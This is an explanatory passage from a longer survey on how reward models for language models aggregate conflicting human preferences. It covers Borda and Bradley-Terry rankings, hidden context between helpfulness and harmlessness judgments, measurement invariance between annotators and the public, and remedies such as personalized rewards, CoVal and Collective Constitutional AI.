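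A real reward model only roughly meets the condition that each response's score can be set independently, because adjusting the network to fit one response changes the scores of others. As a result, the model can contradict even a unanimous preference. Suppose a reward could depend only on length, and people usually prefer longer answers. It would then score the longer of two answers higher even if everybody preferred the shorter one. The survey reports a proof by Ge and colleagues that rewards built as weighted sums of fixed features can fail in this way. Under a full Borda count, a response that everyone prefers to another always has the higher total.

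### Two groups and three responses

Suppose annotators rank three responses $A$, $B$, $C$, and the public ranks them $B$, $C$, $A$. Both groups prefer $B$ to $C$ and disagree only about where $A$ belongs. Annotators supply 55% of the judgments, and everyone compares all pairs equally often and votes according to their ranking.

| Response | Preferred to $A$ | Preferred to $B$ | Preferred to $C$ | Borda total |
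|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 |
| $B$ | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 |
| $C$ | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 |

The Bradley-Terry fit scores $B$ highest, although a majority prefers $A$ to each of the other responses. $B$ is 0.53 points above $A$, and $C$ is 0.99 points below $A$. These scores imply that 63% of people prefer $B$ to $A$, but only 45% do. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes a pooled reward as the preferences of a "mythical" user. That is literally true here, because the scores rank the responses $B$, $A$, $C$, an order that nobody in either group holds.

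The winner depends on how many judgments each group supplied. If annotators supply a share $p$ of the judgments, the total for $A$ is $2p$ and the total for $B$ is $2 - p$, so $A$ wins only if $p$ is above two thirds. A developer can therefore change the result from $B$ to $A$ by buying more annotator judgments, even if no one's preferences change.

The winner also depends on which responses people compared. Without $C$, $A$ beats $B$ by 55% to 45%. Nobody thinks $C$ is the best response, but including it helps $B$ because both groups prefer $B$ to $C$, while only annotators prefer $A$ to $C$. If $A$ and $B$ appear equally often in the comparisons and $C$ makes up less than a tenth of the responses, $A$ still wins.

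Paraphrases have a similar effect. With two near-identical versions of $C$ instead of one, $A$ needs more than three quarters of the judgments to come from annotators, and with eight versions it needs more than 90%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* warns that this problem arises naturally with language models, whose samples often express a few answers in many slightly different wordings. The number of versions of an answer in the data then reflects how the developer sampled them as much as what people prefer.

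Shirali and colleagues checked how often the choice of comparisons could matter with real opinions. They took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, estimated how strongly different groups favoured each answer, and calculated the Borda order that comparisons between the answers would give. Changing how often each answer appeared could alter the order for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top answer for 136. In half of these cases, shifting less than 23% of the appearances from some answers to others was enough. The comparisons were hypothetical, because Pew's respondents had chosen from a list of answers, but the result suggests that the problem can occur outside invented examples.

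How a developer cleans the data can change which response wins. Many developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority verdict. The fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. $A$ wins both of its contests at 55%, so this developer would rank $A$ first, while another developer ranked $B$ first using the same votes.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people may gain from misreporting their preferences. If the annotators in the example pretended to prefer $C$ to $B$, the totals would be 1.10 for $A$, 1.00 for $C$ and 0.90 for $B$, and their favourite, $A$, would win. Paid annotators may have little reason to do this, but organised users who vote on a public website might have more.

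The mix of judgments depends largely on the budget, and the set of responses depends on how the developer sampled them, so neither is a statement of anyone's values. Shirali and colleagues therefore regard a language model trained on pooled preferences as a practical tool, and argue against using it to represent what a population collectively wants.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one score

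Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but that the reward model does not receive, such as who made the judgment or what standard they applied. They studied its effects in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which some comparisons show which response people found more helpful and honest, and others show which they found less harmful.

They trained versions of Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, as reward models on the helpfulness judgments, the harmlessness judgments, or both. They then tested each model on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into answering a harmful request. In each pair, one response was safe and the other complied with the request.

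They also trained reward models that return a distribution of scores instead of a single score. One version gives a mean and a spread, and another gives a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores. The distribution should be wide when a response is preferred in helpfulness judgments but not in harmlessness judgments. A developer can then rank responses by a cautious estimate, such as the score a response has only a 1% chance of falling below. For example, a harmful answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 has a cautious score of −1.3, while a safe answer with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has one of −0.7. Ranking by the cautious score therefore puts the safe answer first, even though its mean is lower.

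| Judgments used | Type of reward | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Mean and spread, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Mean and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Ten scores, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
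| Both | Ten scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The single-score model trained on both kinds of judgment rated the harmful response higher a quarter of the time. It was much safer than the helpfulness model and much more useful than the harmlessness model, whose accuracy on helpfulness was no better than guessing. The cautious ten-score model nearly halved the rate of harmful choices but lowered accuracy by two percentage points. The evidence for the cautious mean-and-spread model is weaker, because it rated the safe response higher in only nine more pairs than the single-score model did.

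The distributions also revealed the conflict without labels for the two standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated how much of the total variation in scores came from differences between the responses, and attributed the rest to hidden context. For the mean-and-spread model, this share was 89% with helpfulness judgments, 77% with harmlessness judgments, and 53% with both. For the ten-score model, the corresponding shares were 63%, 53%, and 41%.

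The researchers had to make the conflict harder to avoid, however, because a reward model could tell from the original prompts which standard to apply. Most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, while the helpfulness prompts were mostly ordinary requests. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the original annotators, it agreed with them only 63% of the time, so its labels were noisy. But the noise affected the separate datasets as well as the combined one, so it doesn't easily explain why the share fell when the two were mixed.

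A reward model trained on preferences from both annotators and the public can avoid conflict in the same way. If annotators judge coding answers and the public judges everyday advice, the network can learn the annotators' preferences for code and the public's for advice, without compromising between the groups on either. A conflict like the one in the experiment arises when both groups judge similar prompts.

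A wide distribution also doesn't show why people disagree or whose view should prevail. A cautious score makes sense when harm is one of the standards, but if it were applied to political satire, it would penalise whatever either group strongly disliked.

The percentages are now mainly of historical interest because they come from a small model and jailbreaks collected in 2023. Later work still represents disagreement, but with different methods. Fang and colleagues' rating thresholds, described earlier, help estimate the mean and spread that comparisons leave uncertain. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* also describes sets of reward models that together reproduce the population's votes, and methods that train on pairwise preferences without turning them into scores.

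### Is the Borda count a fair compromise?

Defenders of the Borda count usually argue that it favours responses that many people find acceptable. In the three-response example, $B$ is the public's first choice and the annotators' second, so nobody ranks it last, whereas 45% of people rank $A$ last. Choosing $B$ gives the majority its second choice so that a large minority doesn't get its last choice.

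How good this compromise is depends on how much annotators dislike $B$. Suppose both groups rate their favourite response 1 and their least favourite 0, and annotators rate $B$ at $b$, somewhere in between. The average rating of $A$ is 0.55, and that of $B$ is $0.55b + 0.45$. $B$ has the higher average whenever $b$ is above about 0.18, so it is the better choice unless annotators think it is nearly as bad as $C$. The Borda count treats each step in a ranking as equally large, which amounts to setting $b$ to 0.5. If $b is 0.1$, $A$ has the higher average, but $B$ still wins the Borda count because the rankings do not change.

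Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count replaces the strength of each person's preference with the response's rank, so it tends to give extreme preferences too little weight. They imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most users find information about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, slightly irritating, but a few need it badly. The Borda count would drop the information, whereas averaging how much it matters to each user would keep it. They also note that giving more weight to the most extreme preferences can be dangerous, so the Borda count's bias is sometimes a safeguard.

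Critics object that broadly acceptable responses can be bland. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count, because they win 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others. Whether favoring the middle option is a fault depends on the task. A developer might want distinctive poems, but would probably prefer medical advice that few people find unacceptable.

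The Borda count's switch from $B$ to $A$ when $C$ is removed is harder to defend. Averaging still chooses $B$, because $B$'s average is 0.725 with or without $C$ if annotators' rating of $B$ stays at 0.5. One defense is that $C$ provides evidence about strength of preference, since the public ranks another response between $B$ and $A$ while annotators rank none between them. This is reasonable if $C$ is a separate answer, but if $C$ is a near copy of $B$, ranking it above $A$ gives no more evidence of how much the public dislikes $A$ than ranking $B$ above $A$ already did.

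Shirali and colleagues defend averaging with a proof. Comparisons do not determine the zero point of a person's rewards, so a rule for combining rewards should give the same ranking when a constant is added to all of one group's rewards. Suppose annotators value two responses at 4 and 2, and the public values them at 1 and 2. A rule that picks the response with the highest minimum value selects the second. If we add 5 to both of the public's values, nobody's choices change, but the rule now selects the first. A weighted average gives the same ranking either way, and under mild conditions it is the only kind of rule that does. However, the proof does not determine the weights, and the average is meaningful only if one person's points are comparable with another's.

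Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count and the average rank responses in the same order if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Careless voting may nearly meet this condition, but guidelines that make annotators favour hedged answers do not, because they shift one group's judgments of one kind of response.

Both defences also depend on the assumption that the pool consists of the people whose preferences should count. In the example, the annotators' 55% share is a fact about the dataset. If the reward is meant to represent only the public, $B$ should win under the Borda count, majority rule and averaging, however many judgments the annotators supply.

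### What it takes to learn the average

Anonymous comparisons don't record how strongly people feel, so a developer cannot recover the average reward from them, however many there are. Shirali and colleagues ask how much the developer would have to know about who made each judgment. They study direct alignment methods, which need no separate reward model, such as Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO).

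Suppose half the population values one response two points more than another, and the other half values them equally. The average gap is one point. The first response gets 69.0% of the votes, from which DPO infers a gap of only 0.80. It underestimates the gap because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens out, so a stronger preference adds fewer and fewer votes. If $m$ is the average gap and $V$ is the variance of the gap between people, a better approximation is

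$$P(A \succ B) \approx \sigma(m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(m)\,V$$

where $\sigma''$ measures how sharply the curve bends. DPO leaves out the last term. To estimate $V$, the developer needs pairs of judgments that came from the same person, but no name, age or other information. Like the measure of lasting disagreement described earlier, the estimate relies on how closely one person's choices are related, which a second model learns. In the example, the corrected gap is 1.01, which is almost exactly right. The approximation gets worse as people's preferences move further apart.

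The correction only requires linking two judgments to the same person, and it helped in a simulation with three types of user. Ordinary DPO favoured a middling response, while the corrected version moved towards the responses with the highest average reward. The correction worked better when the researchers made it stronger than the theory prescribes, which suggests that the approximation missed part of the effect.

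With more information, the developer can recover the average exactly. Suppose one person of each type judges every pair, and $\Delta_u$ is the gap between the two responses for type $u$. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose } A)}{P(\text{all choose } B)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}$$

In the example, the gaps are 2 and 0. Both people choose the first response 44.0% of the time and the second 6.0% of the time. The ratio of these two rates is $e^2$, so the gaps add up to 2 and average 1. The calculation uses only the half of the data where both people agree.

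Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of user, no direct method of this kind can learn from disagreements between the types and still be consistent, meaning that it reaches the right answer as the data grow. Any consistent training loss has to ignore every pair on which the types disagree, and those are the pairs where a developer most needs guidance. With ten types and pairs that each type finds evenly matched, only about one pair in 500 would get a unanimous verdict.

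Their test with Llama 3 8B understates this cost. They simulated three types of user with different preferences about length, and trained models on either random users' judgments or unanimous ones. Unanimous judgments raised agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO, and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a separate reward model. But they kept drawing new judgments for each pair until all three types agreed, and a developer using real people would have to pay for the unused judgments too. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores avoids this waste, if the developer knows everyone's type and can afford the extra models.

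### What training on the score adds

The discussion so far has been about which response gets the highest score. When a language model is trained on the scores, the result also depends on the size of the gaps between them and the weight $\beta$ of the drift penalty.

In the example without $C$, 55% of people prefer $A$ and the fitted gap is 0.20 points. If the model starts out equally likely to produce either response and $\beta = 1$, training to the optimum makes it produce $A$ 55% of the time, which matches the votes. With $\beta = 0.1$, it produces $A$ 88% of the time, a narrowing that researchers call preference collapse.

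With $C$ included, training magnifies a result that the majority opposes. If all three responses start out equally likely, the model produces $B$ 72% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and more than 99% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the 55% of people who prefer $A$ to $B$ would almost never see $A$.

Gölz and colleagues measure how much average value people can lose under this kind of training. They assume each person values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model with steepness $\eta$. An alignment method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any language model could achieve to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means people may get only half the average value that was possible.

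Some loss is unavoidable. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

With $\eta = 5$, people choose a response they value at 1 over one they value at 0 in 99.3% of cases, so they make few errors. The bound is still 2.5, which means that in some populations no method would achieve more than about 40% of the best possible average.

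Ordinary RLHF can do worse than this minimum. Without a limit on drift, the language model always produces the response with the highest Borda count. For large $\eta$, the distortion is then at least about $\eta$, which is twice the minimum, and grows at most in proportion to $\eta^2$. With a limit on drift, which developers use in practice, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\eta$. This is probably because the model can no longer move entirely to the top response, so errors in the size of the gaps affect how it divides its probability among the rest.

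These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues do not claim that typical populations come close to them. But the guarantees also depend on how the developer chooses pairs. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF with a limit on drift has no upper bound for a given $\eta$. Developers create this kind of dependence when they deliberately pair a hedged answer with a direct one, as some of the tests described earlier require. Adding such pairs to the training data can make the resulting score less reliable.

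## What can be done when the tests fail?

If the invariance tests fail between annotators and the public, the developer still has to train the reward model on something. Every option replaces the failed assumption with another, which may be easier or harder to defend.

### Pooling anyway

The simplest course is to pool the judgments anyway. Researchers who compare values across countries have long argued about whether this is legitimate, because their questionnaires often fail the same tests. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-invariance?*, call the problem overstated. They claim that a failed test is inconclusive, because it doesn't show that people in different countries understand the questions differently, and inconsequential, because the scores can still be useful.

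The first claim rests on the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends. If half the people in one country agree with each of two statements, the correlation between the answers can be as high as 1. If half the people in another country agree with the first statement but 95% agree with the second, the correlation cannot exceed 0.23, because so few people disagree with the second. The loadings may therefore differ even if everyone reads both statements the same way.

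For the second claim, Welzel and colleagues check whether scores correlate with other variables as theory predicts. For example, a score for valuing personal freedom might be expected to rise with a country's level of democracy. They also treat such a score as a composite of its items, like a wealth index that adds up savings and property, rather than as a measure of a trait that causes the answers. The items in a composite don't have to correlate in the same way everywhere.

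Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. A correlation across countries is informative only if the countries' scores are comparable, which is what the invariance test was supposed to check. Fischer and colleagues, in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, add that biased scores can produce the expected correlations. Suppose people in poorer countries tend to agree with any statement, and agreeing lowers the score. The score will then rise with national wealth even if values are the same everywhere. Welzel and colleagues answer both replies in *Against the Mainstream* with a mathematical proof that differences in group averages produce non-invariance on scales with fixed ends. The proof supports their first claim, but it doesn't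 show that scores are comparable when the test fails for other reasons.

Other psychometricians reject the requirement on different grounds. They argue that the average difference between two groups can be meaningful even if the difference varies from item to item, just as a drug's average effect can be meaningful even if patients respond to it differently. When everyone answers the same fixed questionnaire, its items define what it measures, so removing the items on which groups differ changes what it measures.

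This argument applies poorly to reward models, because a small average error can still greatly change what the trained language model does. Suppose the annotators' and the public's scales agree on 19 of 20 kinds of response, but the annotators' scale overrates the twentieth, hedged answers, by 1.5 points. The average error is only 0.075 points. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.5$, however, training to the optimum on the annotators' scale makes hedged answers $e^{1.5/0.5}$, or about 20, times as likely relative to other answers as training on the public's scale would. The reward model must also score new responses that neither group has judged, whereas a questionnaire's items are fixed.

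The point about scales with fixed ends applies to ratings from 1 to 100, but less to comparisons, because log-odds have no upper limit. Checking outcomes carries over best to reward models. A developer can train one language model on the pooled reward and another on the public's judgments alone, then ask a fresh sample of the public to compare their answers. Meuleman and colleagues' objection is weaker here because a single population judges both models, so no scores are compared between groups. But the result is an average, so a model that wins overall could still do worse on political topics.

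Even passing the tests would not have guaranteed that pooling was safe. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, show that scalar invariance is enough for comparing groups' average traits when questions have several ordered answers, but not when they have only two, as in a choice between two responses. Bratt (2025) makes the broader point that invariance does not guarantee that both groups' answers measure the same thing, which is called equivalence. For example, annotators might choose the more accurate response and the public the more confident one. If confidence and accuracy always went together in the test responses, the groups would pass every test but later disagree when a response was confident but wrong.

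### Letting some items differ

Partial invariance keeps the shared scale for items that work the same way in both groups and lets the others differ. In the worked example, the developer would keep completeness and correctness as anchors and give the public its own term for hedging. The shared scale would then depend on those two anchors. If the public's choices on correctness were less decisive because people couldn't tell which answer was right, the estimated unit would be too small and every conversion based on it would be wrong.

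In a questionnaire study, an item that the researcher frees stops contributing to the comparison between groups. A hedged answer can't be left out, because the reward model still has to score it. On the annotators' scale, it scores 1.0 above the direct answer. The public's log-odds of −1.0, divided by the unit of 0.5, place it 2.0 below. Testing for partial invariance can show where a choice between these values is necessary, but the developer still has to make it. If the reward is meant to represent the public, −2.0 is the relevant figure, and it depends on however many public votes there are on hedged answers.

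Asparouhov and Muthén's alignment method (2014) automates the search for items that differ. The researcher fits a model to each group separately, then looks for the zero point and unit that leave most items with tiny differences and a few with large ones. The penalty for a difference grows roughly with its square root, so four differences of 0.25 add 2 to the total penalty, while a single difference of 1 adds 1.

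Comparisons have no zero point to align, but minimizing the same alignment penalty can set the unit in the worked example. A unit of 0.5 fits two pairs exactly and is off by 1.5 on the hedged pair, for a total penalty of 1.22. A unit of 0.25 is off by less than that on each of the three pairs, but the total penalty is 2.32. Minimizing the penalty therefore gives 0.5, whereas least squares gave 0.25. With one correctness pair and three hedged pairs, however, it would give −1, as removing anchors in stages did, because most of the pairs would share the same distortion.

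Bayesian approximate invariance assumes instead that every item differs a little between groups and that these differences follow a bell curve centred on zero. Suppose the public's average rating equals the annotators' on three questions and is two points lower on a fourth. The alignment method would treat the groups as equal and the fourth question as the exception. The Bayesian method would put the public about half a point lower overall, with all four questions deviating somewhat from that difference. Both descriptions fit the averages perfectly, so the result depends on which assumption the researcher makes.

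A developer can at least check how much the choice of method matters by leaving out one kind of pair at a time. The least-squares unit is 0.5 without the hedged pair, 0.2 without the completeness pair and −0.25 without the correctness pair. If the unit hardly changed, the choice of method would matter little, but this range is too wide to put much trust in any single conversion.

Freeing items also makes scores harder to compare when there are more than two groups. Suppose the developer frees hedging for the British public and tone for the Indian public. A different set of items then links each public to the annotators, so a difference between the two publics' scores might reflect the items rather than their preferences.

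### Repairing the question

The first two options use the existing data, but if the groups understood the task differently, the developer can collect better data instead. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* treats invariance as a causal concept, so researchers can learn from a failure about what produces the answers. For a reward scale, it helps to ask how belonging to a group affects a choice other than through the response's quality. It might do so through the guidelines or the wording of the question.

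Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, uses InstructGPT to show how vague annotation instructions can be. OpenAI told annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator could interpret those words according to company policy, the community's standards or their own views. The dataset then mixes answers to different questions, which Coyne calls fragmentation, and he suggests that this may partly explain why annotators so often disagree.

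Coyne offers wordings that remove the ambiguity in different directions:

- "Which best fits company policy?" asks annotators to apply the developer's standard.
- "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" asks them to predict other people's views.
- "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" asks for a decision.

Someone could answer yes to the second question and no to the third without contradicting themselves. If annotators answered the first kind of question and the public answered the third, some of the gap between them would disappear once both groups answered the same question.

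Splitting a broad criterion into parts also helps. Coyne notes that the HelpSteer dataset divides helpfulness into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and cites evidence that judgments of separate aspects work better than overall ones. Splitting can also clarify what people disagree about. Annotators and the public might agree that one response is more accurate and another is warmer, and disagree only about which quality matters more. Rewording won't resolve that disagreement, but the developer can train separate scores for accuracy and warmth on judgments from both groups and set the weights openly.

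The drawbacks are that four questions take longer to answer than one, and that annotators have already made hundreds of thousands of comparisons using the old question. A developer could relabel a sample under the new wording to learn which kinds of old comparison are still usable. The developer should also repeat the invariance test on new responses, because someone who tries ten wordings on one small sample and keeps the one with the smallest gap may have chosen a wording whose gap was small by chance.

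### Keeping separate scales

When the groups understand the question alike and still disagree, the developer can train one reward model for each group. This avoids a pooled ranking that nobody holds, such as the order $B$, $A$, $C$ in the three-response example. Separate models also record what each group prefers, while the distribution of scores described earlier would only show that the groups disagree. The developer then needs a rule for choosing between the models.

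If the reward is supposed to represent the public, one option is to use only the public's scale and correct the sample with poststratification. But few public judgments are available, so this scale will be noisy on prompts unlike those in the survey. Using the annotators' scale for those prompts is reasonable for arithmetic or code but less so for politics.

Another rule is to take a weighted average, which brings back the problem of units. In the worked example, the hedged answer leads by 1.0 on the annotators' scale and trails by 1.0 on the public's, so an equally weighted average is zero. If the developer first converts the public's scale into the annotators' units, the answer trails by 2.0 on the public's scale and the average is −0.5. Keeping the scales separate therefore avoids the invariance assumption only if their scores are not added together.

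Jury learning, which Coyne takes from Gordon and colleagues (2022), predicts votes instead of adding scores. A model learns to predict how each person in the dataset would judge an item. The developer then specifies a jury, such as nine members of the public and three annotators, and uses its predicted verdict. About 38% of that jury would choose the hedged answer, compared with 73% of a jury of annotators only. The developer sets the proportions, so they no longer depend on how many judgments each group supplied. However, votes don't record strength of preference, and the verdict depends on how accurately the model predicts people who may have judged few items.

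Coyne also describes a method from Ramesh and colleagues (2024) that gives priority to groups whose preferences the model fits worst. For example, a reward model could minimise whichever group's average training penalty is larger. On a single pair of responses, if both groups prefer the same one, the score gap matches that of the group with the weaker preference, so the complete answer leads by the public's 0.5 rather than the annotators' 1.0. If the groups prefer opposite responses, both responses get the same score, regardless of group size.

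This rule protects a small public sample from being outweighed. But it treats annotators as a group with its own claim to fair treatment, which makes little sense if their only role is to help estimate what the public wants. Even a perfect model also incurs a higher penalty on a more divided group. The minimum average penalty is 0.66 on a pair that splits 62–38 and 0.58 on one that splits 73–27. Over many pairs, the rule could therefore keep favouring the public because its choices are less predictable.

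### Base rewards with personal weights

A developer can also share some of the structure between people and let the rest vary. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write person $i$'s reward as

$$r_i(x,A) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_{ij}\,\phi_j(x,A)$$

Here $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_J$ are base rewards that everyone shares, and $\lambda_{ij}$ is the weight person $i$ gives to $\phi_j$. The Bradley-Terry formula then applies to each person's own reward.

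Two base rewards are enough for the worked example. The first measures completeness and correctness on the annotators' scale, and the second is 1 for a hedged answer and 0 for a direct one. Annotators weight them 1 and 1, and the public weights them 0.5 and −1. These weights reproduce all six log-odds exactly, which no single scale with separate units could do. The model drops the requirement that the groups' weights be proportional, but it still assumes that everyone cares about the same base rewards and understands them the same way.

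These base rewards come from differences in people's choices, whereas the components of Decomposed Reward Models describe how responses vary. Shenfeld and colleagues arrange the choices in a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses. They factorize the table to get initial weights and base rewards, then adjust both to fit the choices better. The solution isn't unique, because doubling a base reward and halving everyone's weight on it leaves every prediction unchanged. They therefore penalize large weights, which also makes training more stable.

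For a new person, the method keeps the base rewards fixed and estimates only the weights. It picks each question to reduce uncertainty about those weights as much as possible. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

Most of the evidence comes from simulated users:

| Test | Whose preferences | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes dataset | 84 invented users, each with two traits such as preferring short answers, played by language models | Win rate over 25% higher than with one shared reward |
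| PRISM | Real participants, with language models supplying extra judgments | Personalised responses beat ordinary ones 76.7% of the time after five answers and 80.2% after ten |
| Live test | 28 human volunteers | Personalised responses beat GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time |

In the first two tests, a language model also judged which response won. PRISM needed the simulated judgments because the method requires participants to judge the same responses, which they rarely did. On this dataset, instructions that participants wrote for themselves won 61.9% of the time, so learning from choices seemed to work better than asking people to describe their preferences.

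The live test is the best evidence about people. Each volunteer made 15 choices from which the method learned their weights, then 15 more that tested it. The base rewards came from simulated users, so some of what the method learned from them carried over to real people. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from 57.4% to 76.6%. Some of the advantage could come from changes that almost anyone would like, and showing volunteers responses written for somebody else would help measure how much.

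With this method, a developer with many annotators and a small public sample could learn the base rewards from the annotators' comparisons and ask the public only enough questions to estimate its weights. The first stage would still need some members of the public, or at least a varied group of annotators who work without the guidelines, because the method finds base rewards from disagreement. If the guidelines make every annotator favour hedged answers to the same degree, the method cannot separate hedging from the other qualities that annotators reward, and no weights can then represent a public that likes complete answers but dislikes hedged ones.

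Personal weights also don't settle how a model should behave when it has to treat everyone alike. Averaging the public's weights would give more influence to people who choose consistently, because they will have larger weights than people with the same priorities who choose erratically. And if a user prefers answers that flatter their political views, the developer may not want to personalise at all.

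### Asking for reasons

All of these methods infer what people value from what they choose, and the alternative is to ask them. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this in the collective alignment survey discussed earlier. After ranking the responses to each prompt, participants rated six criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, one criterion was to include evidence from real pilot schemes, and another penalised any hint that poorer people are lazy.

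Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove unclear or irrelevant criteria, which left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. They published the resulting data in two versions. CoVal-full keeps all the criteria, including contradictory ones. CoVal-core keeps up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per prompt, so it tends to favour the dominant views among participants.

A response's CoVal-core score is the share of the criteria it meets. For CoVal-full, each criterion the response meets contributes its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. The score is the sum of these contributions divided by the highest achievable score. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average contributes $5 \times 2 = 10$. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10, and that nobody else saw, also contributes $10 \times 1 = 10$. CoVal records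 reasons in detail, but turning them into a score still requires deciding how much each person counts.

To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank three responses to each of up to 20 prompts. The responses were the original favourite, a revision that followed the criteria, and a revision that aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity. The higher-scoring response won slightly over 60% of individual comparisons. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs, a higher figure partly because combining rankings averages out people's disagreements. CoVal-core did as well as CoVal-full on both measures.

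An accuracy of 60% would be modest for a reward model, but a developer can see where a score comes from. When a parent asked for help talking to a child about their beliefs on being gay, GPT-5 Thinking met all four core criteria and GPT-5 Chat met two. One that GPT-5 Chat missed was encouraging the parent to express unconditional love. Someone who thinks an assistant shouldn't promote that as a norm can delete the criterion and see whether the result changes, which an ordinary reward doesn't allow. In this case, GPT-5 Thinking still wins by three criteria to two.

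People's reasons for their choices could also show that annotators and the public disagree less than the choices suggest. Suppose annotators prefer hedged answers because they want uncertainty acknowledged, while the public prefers direct answers because it wants the conclusion first. A response that states the conclusion and then explains how certain it is would satisfy both. If the public instead objects to any mention of uncertainty, no response would satisfy both groups.

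Stated reasons also have weaknesses. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants' stated priorities barely predicted which measured features of responses they rewarded. Annotators and the public might also use the range from −10 to 10 differently, so the criteria need invariance tests too. Hitzig and colleagues warn that a language model trained on such scores could learn to write long, checklist-like answers, and they present CoVal mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research.

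An earlier project went further and trained a language model on principles written by the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) built on Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a language model compares responses using a written list of principles and its judgments replace some human ones. The project recruited 1,002 Americans, representative of adults by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants proposed principles and voted on one another's, casting 38,252 votes. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

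To decide which statements to adopt, Huang and colleagues used an explicit rule across groups. An algorithm divided participants into two groups by their voting patterns, and each statement $s$ received a group-aware consensus score:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Suppose one of two groups contains 80% of participants. If 99% of that group and 60% of the other support a statement, its overall support is 91% but its score is 0.59. A second statement, supported by 86% of each group, has less overall support but a score of 0.74. The cutoff was about 0.72, so only the second statement would have passed. The rule prevents a large group from outvoting a small one, but the result depends on how many groups the algorithm finds. With three groups at 86% support, the second statement's score would fall to 0.64 and it would fail. If a developer treated annotators and the public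 as the two groups, annotators could block principles that nearly all of the public wanted.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their principles, one using the public's list and the other Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and the two models did about equally well at mathematics and general knowledge. Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness. Anthropic's model scored 22 points higher on harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons, although the paper labels this result inconsistently.

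The public's model also matched Americans' political opinions less well than the other model did, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model declining to give an opinion more often, which fits the public's request for impartiality. People may not want an assistant to have the same opinions they do, so a developer who used opinion polls to represent the public could train the wrong behaviour.

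The experiment is weaker evidence that the public got what it wanted. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well a model follows its principles, and the people who compared the models were paid raters, not the participants who wrote the principles. Both models also learned helpfulness from the same human feedback, so annotators' preferences remained in the training. Constitutional AI combines those preferences with the language model's verdicts in a single preference model, which again raises the question of whether two sources, this time human and AI judgments, belong on one scale.

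### What the annotators are for

The appropriate remedy depends on why the developer consults annotators. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, as representatives whose decisions the developer has reason to follow even when it disagrees.

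OpenAI described InstructGPT's annotators as having the first role, writing that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences. Coyne reads Anthropic's early work on helpfulness and harmlessness as fitting the second role, because Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret both words for themselves and did not screen them for agreement. A representative sample of the public might have the third role if the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions.

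Coyne doesn't discuss invariance, but the roles imply different responses to a failed test:

| Role | What a gap between annotators and the public suggests | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgment | Possibly nothing wrong, if annotators agree with the developer | Clarify the guidelines and keep the annotators' scale separate |
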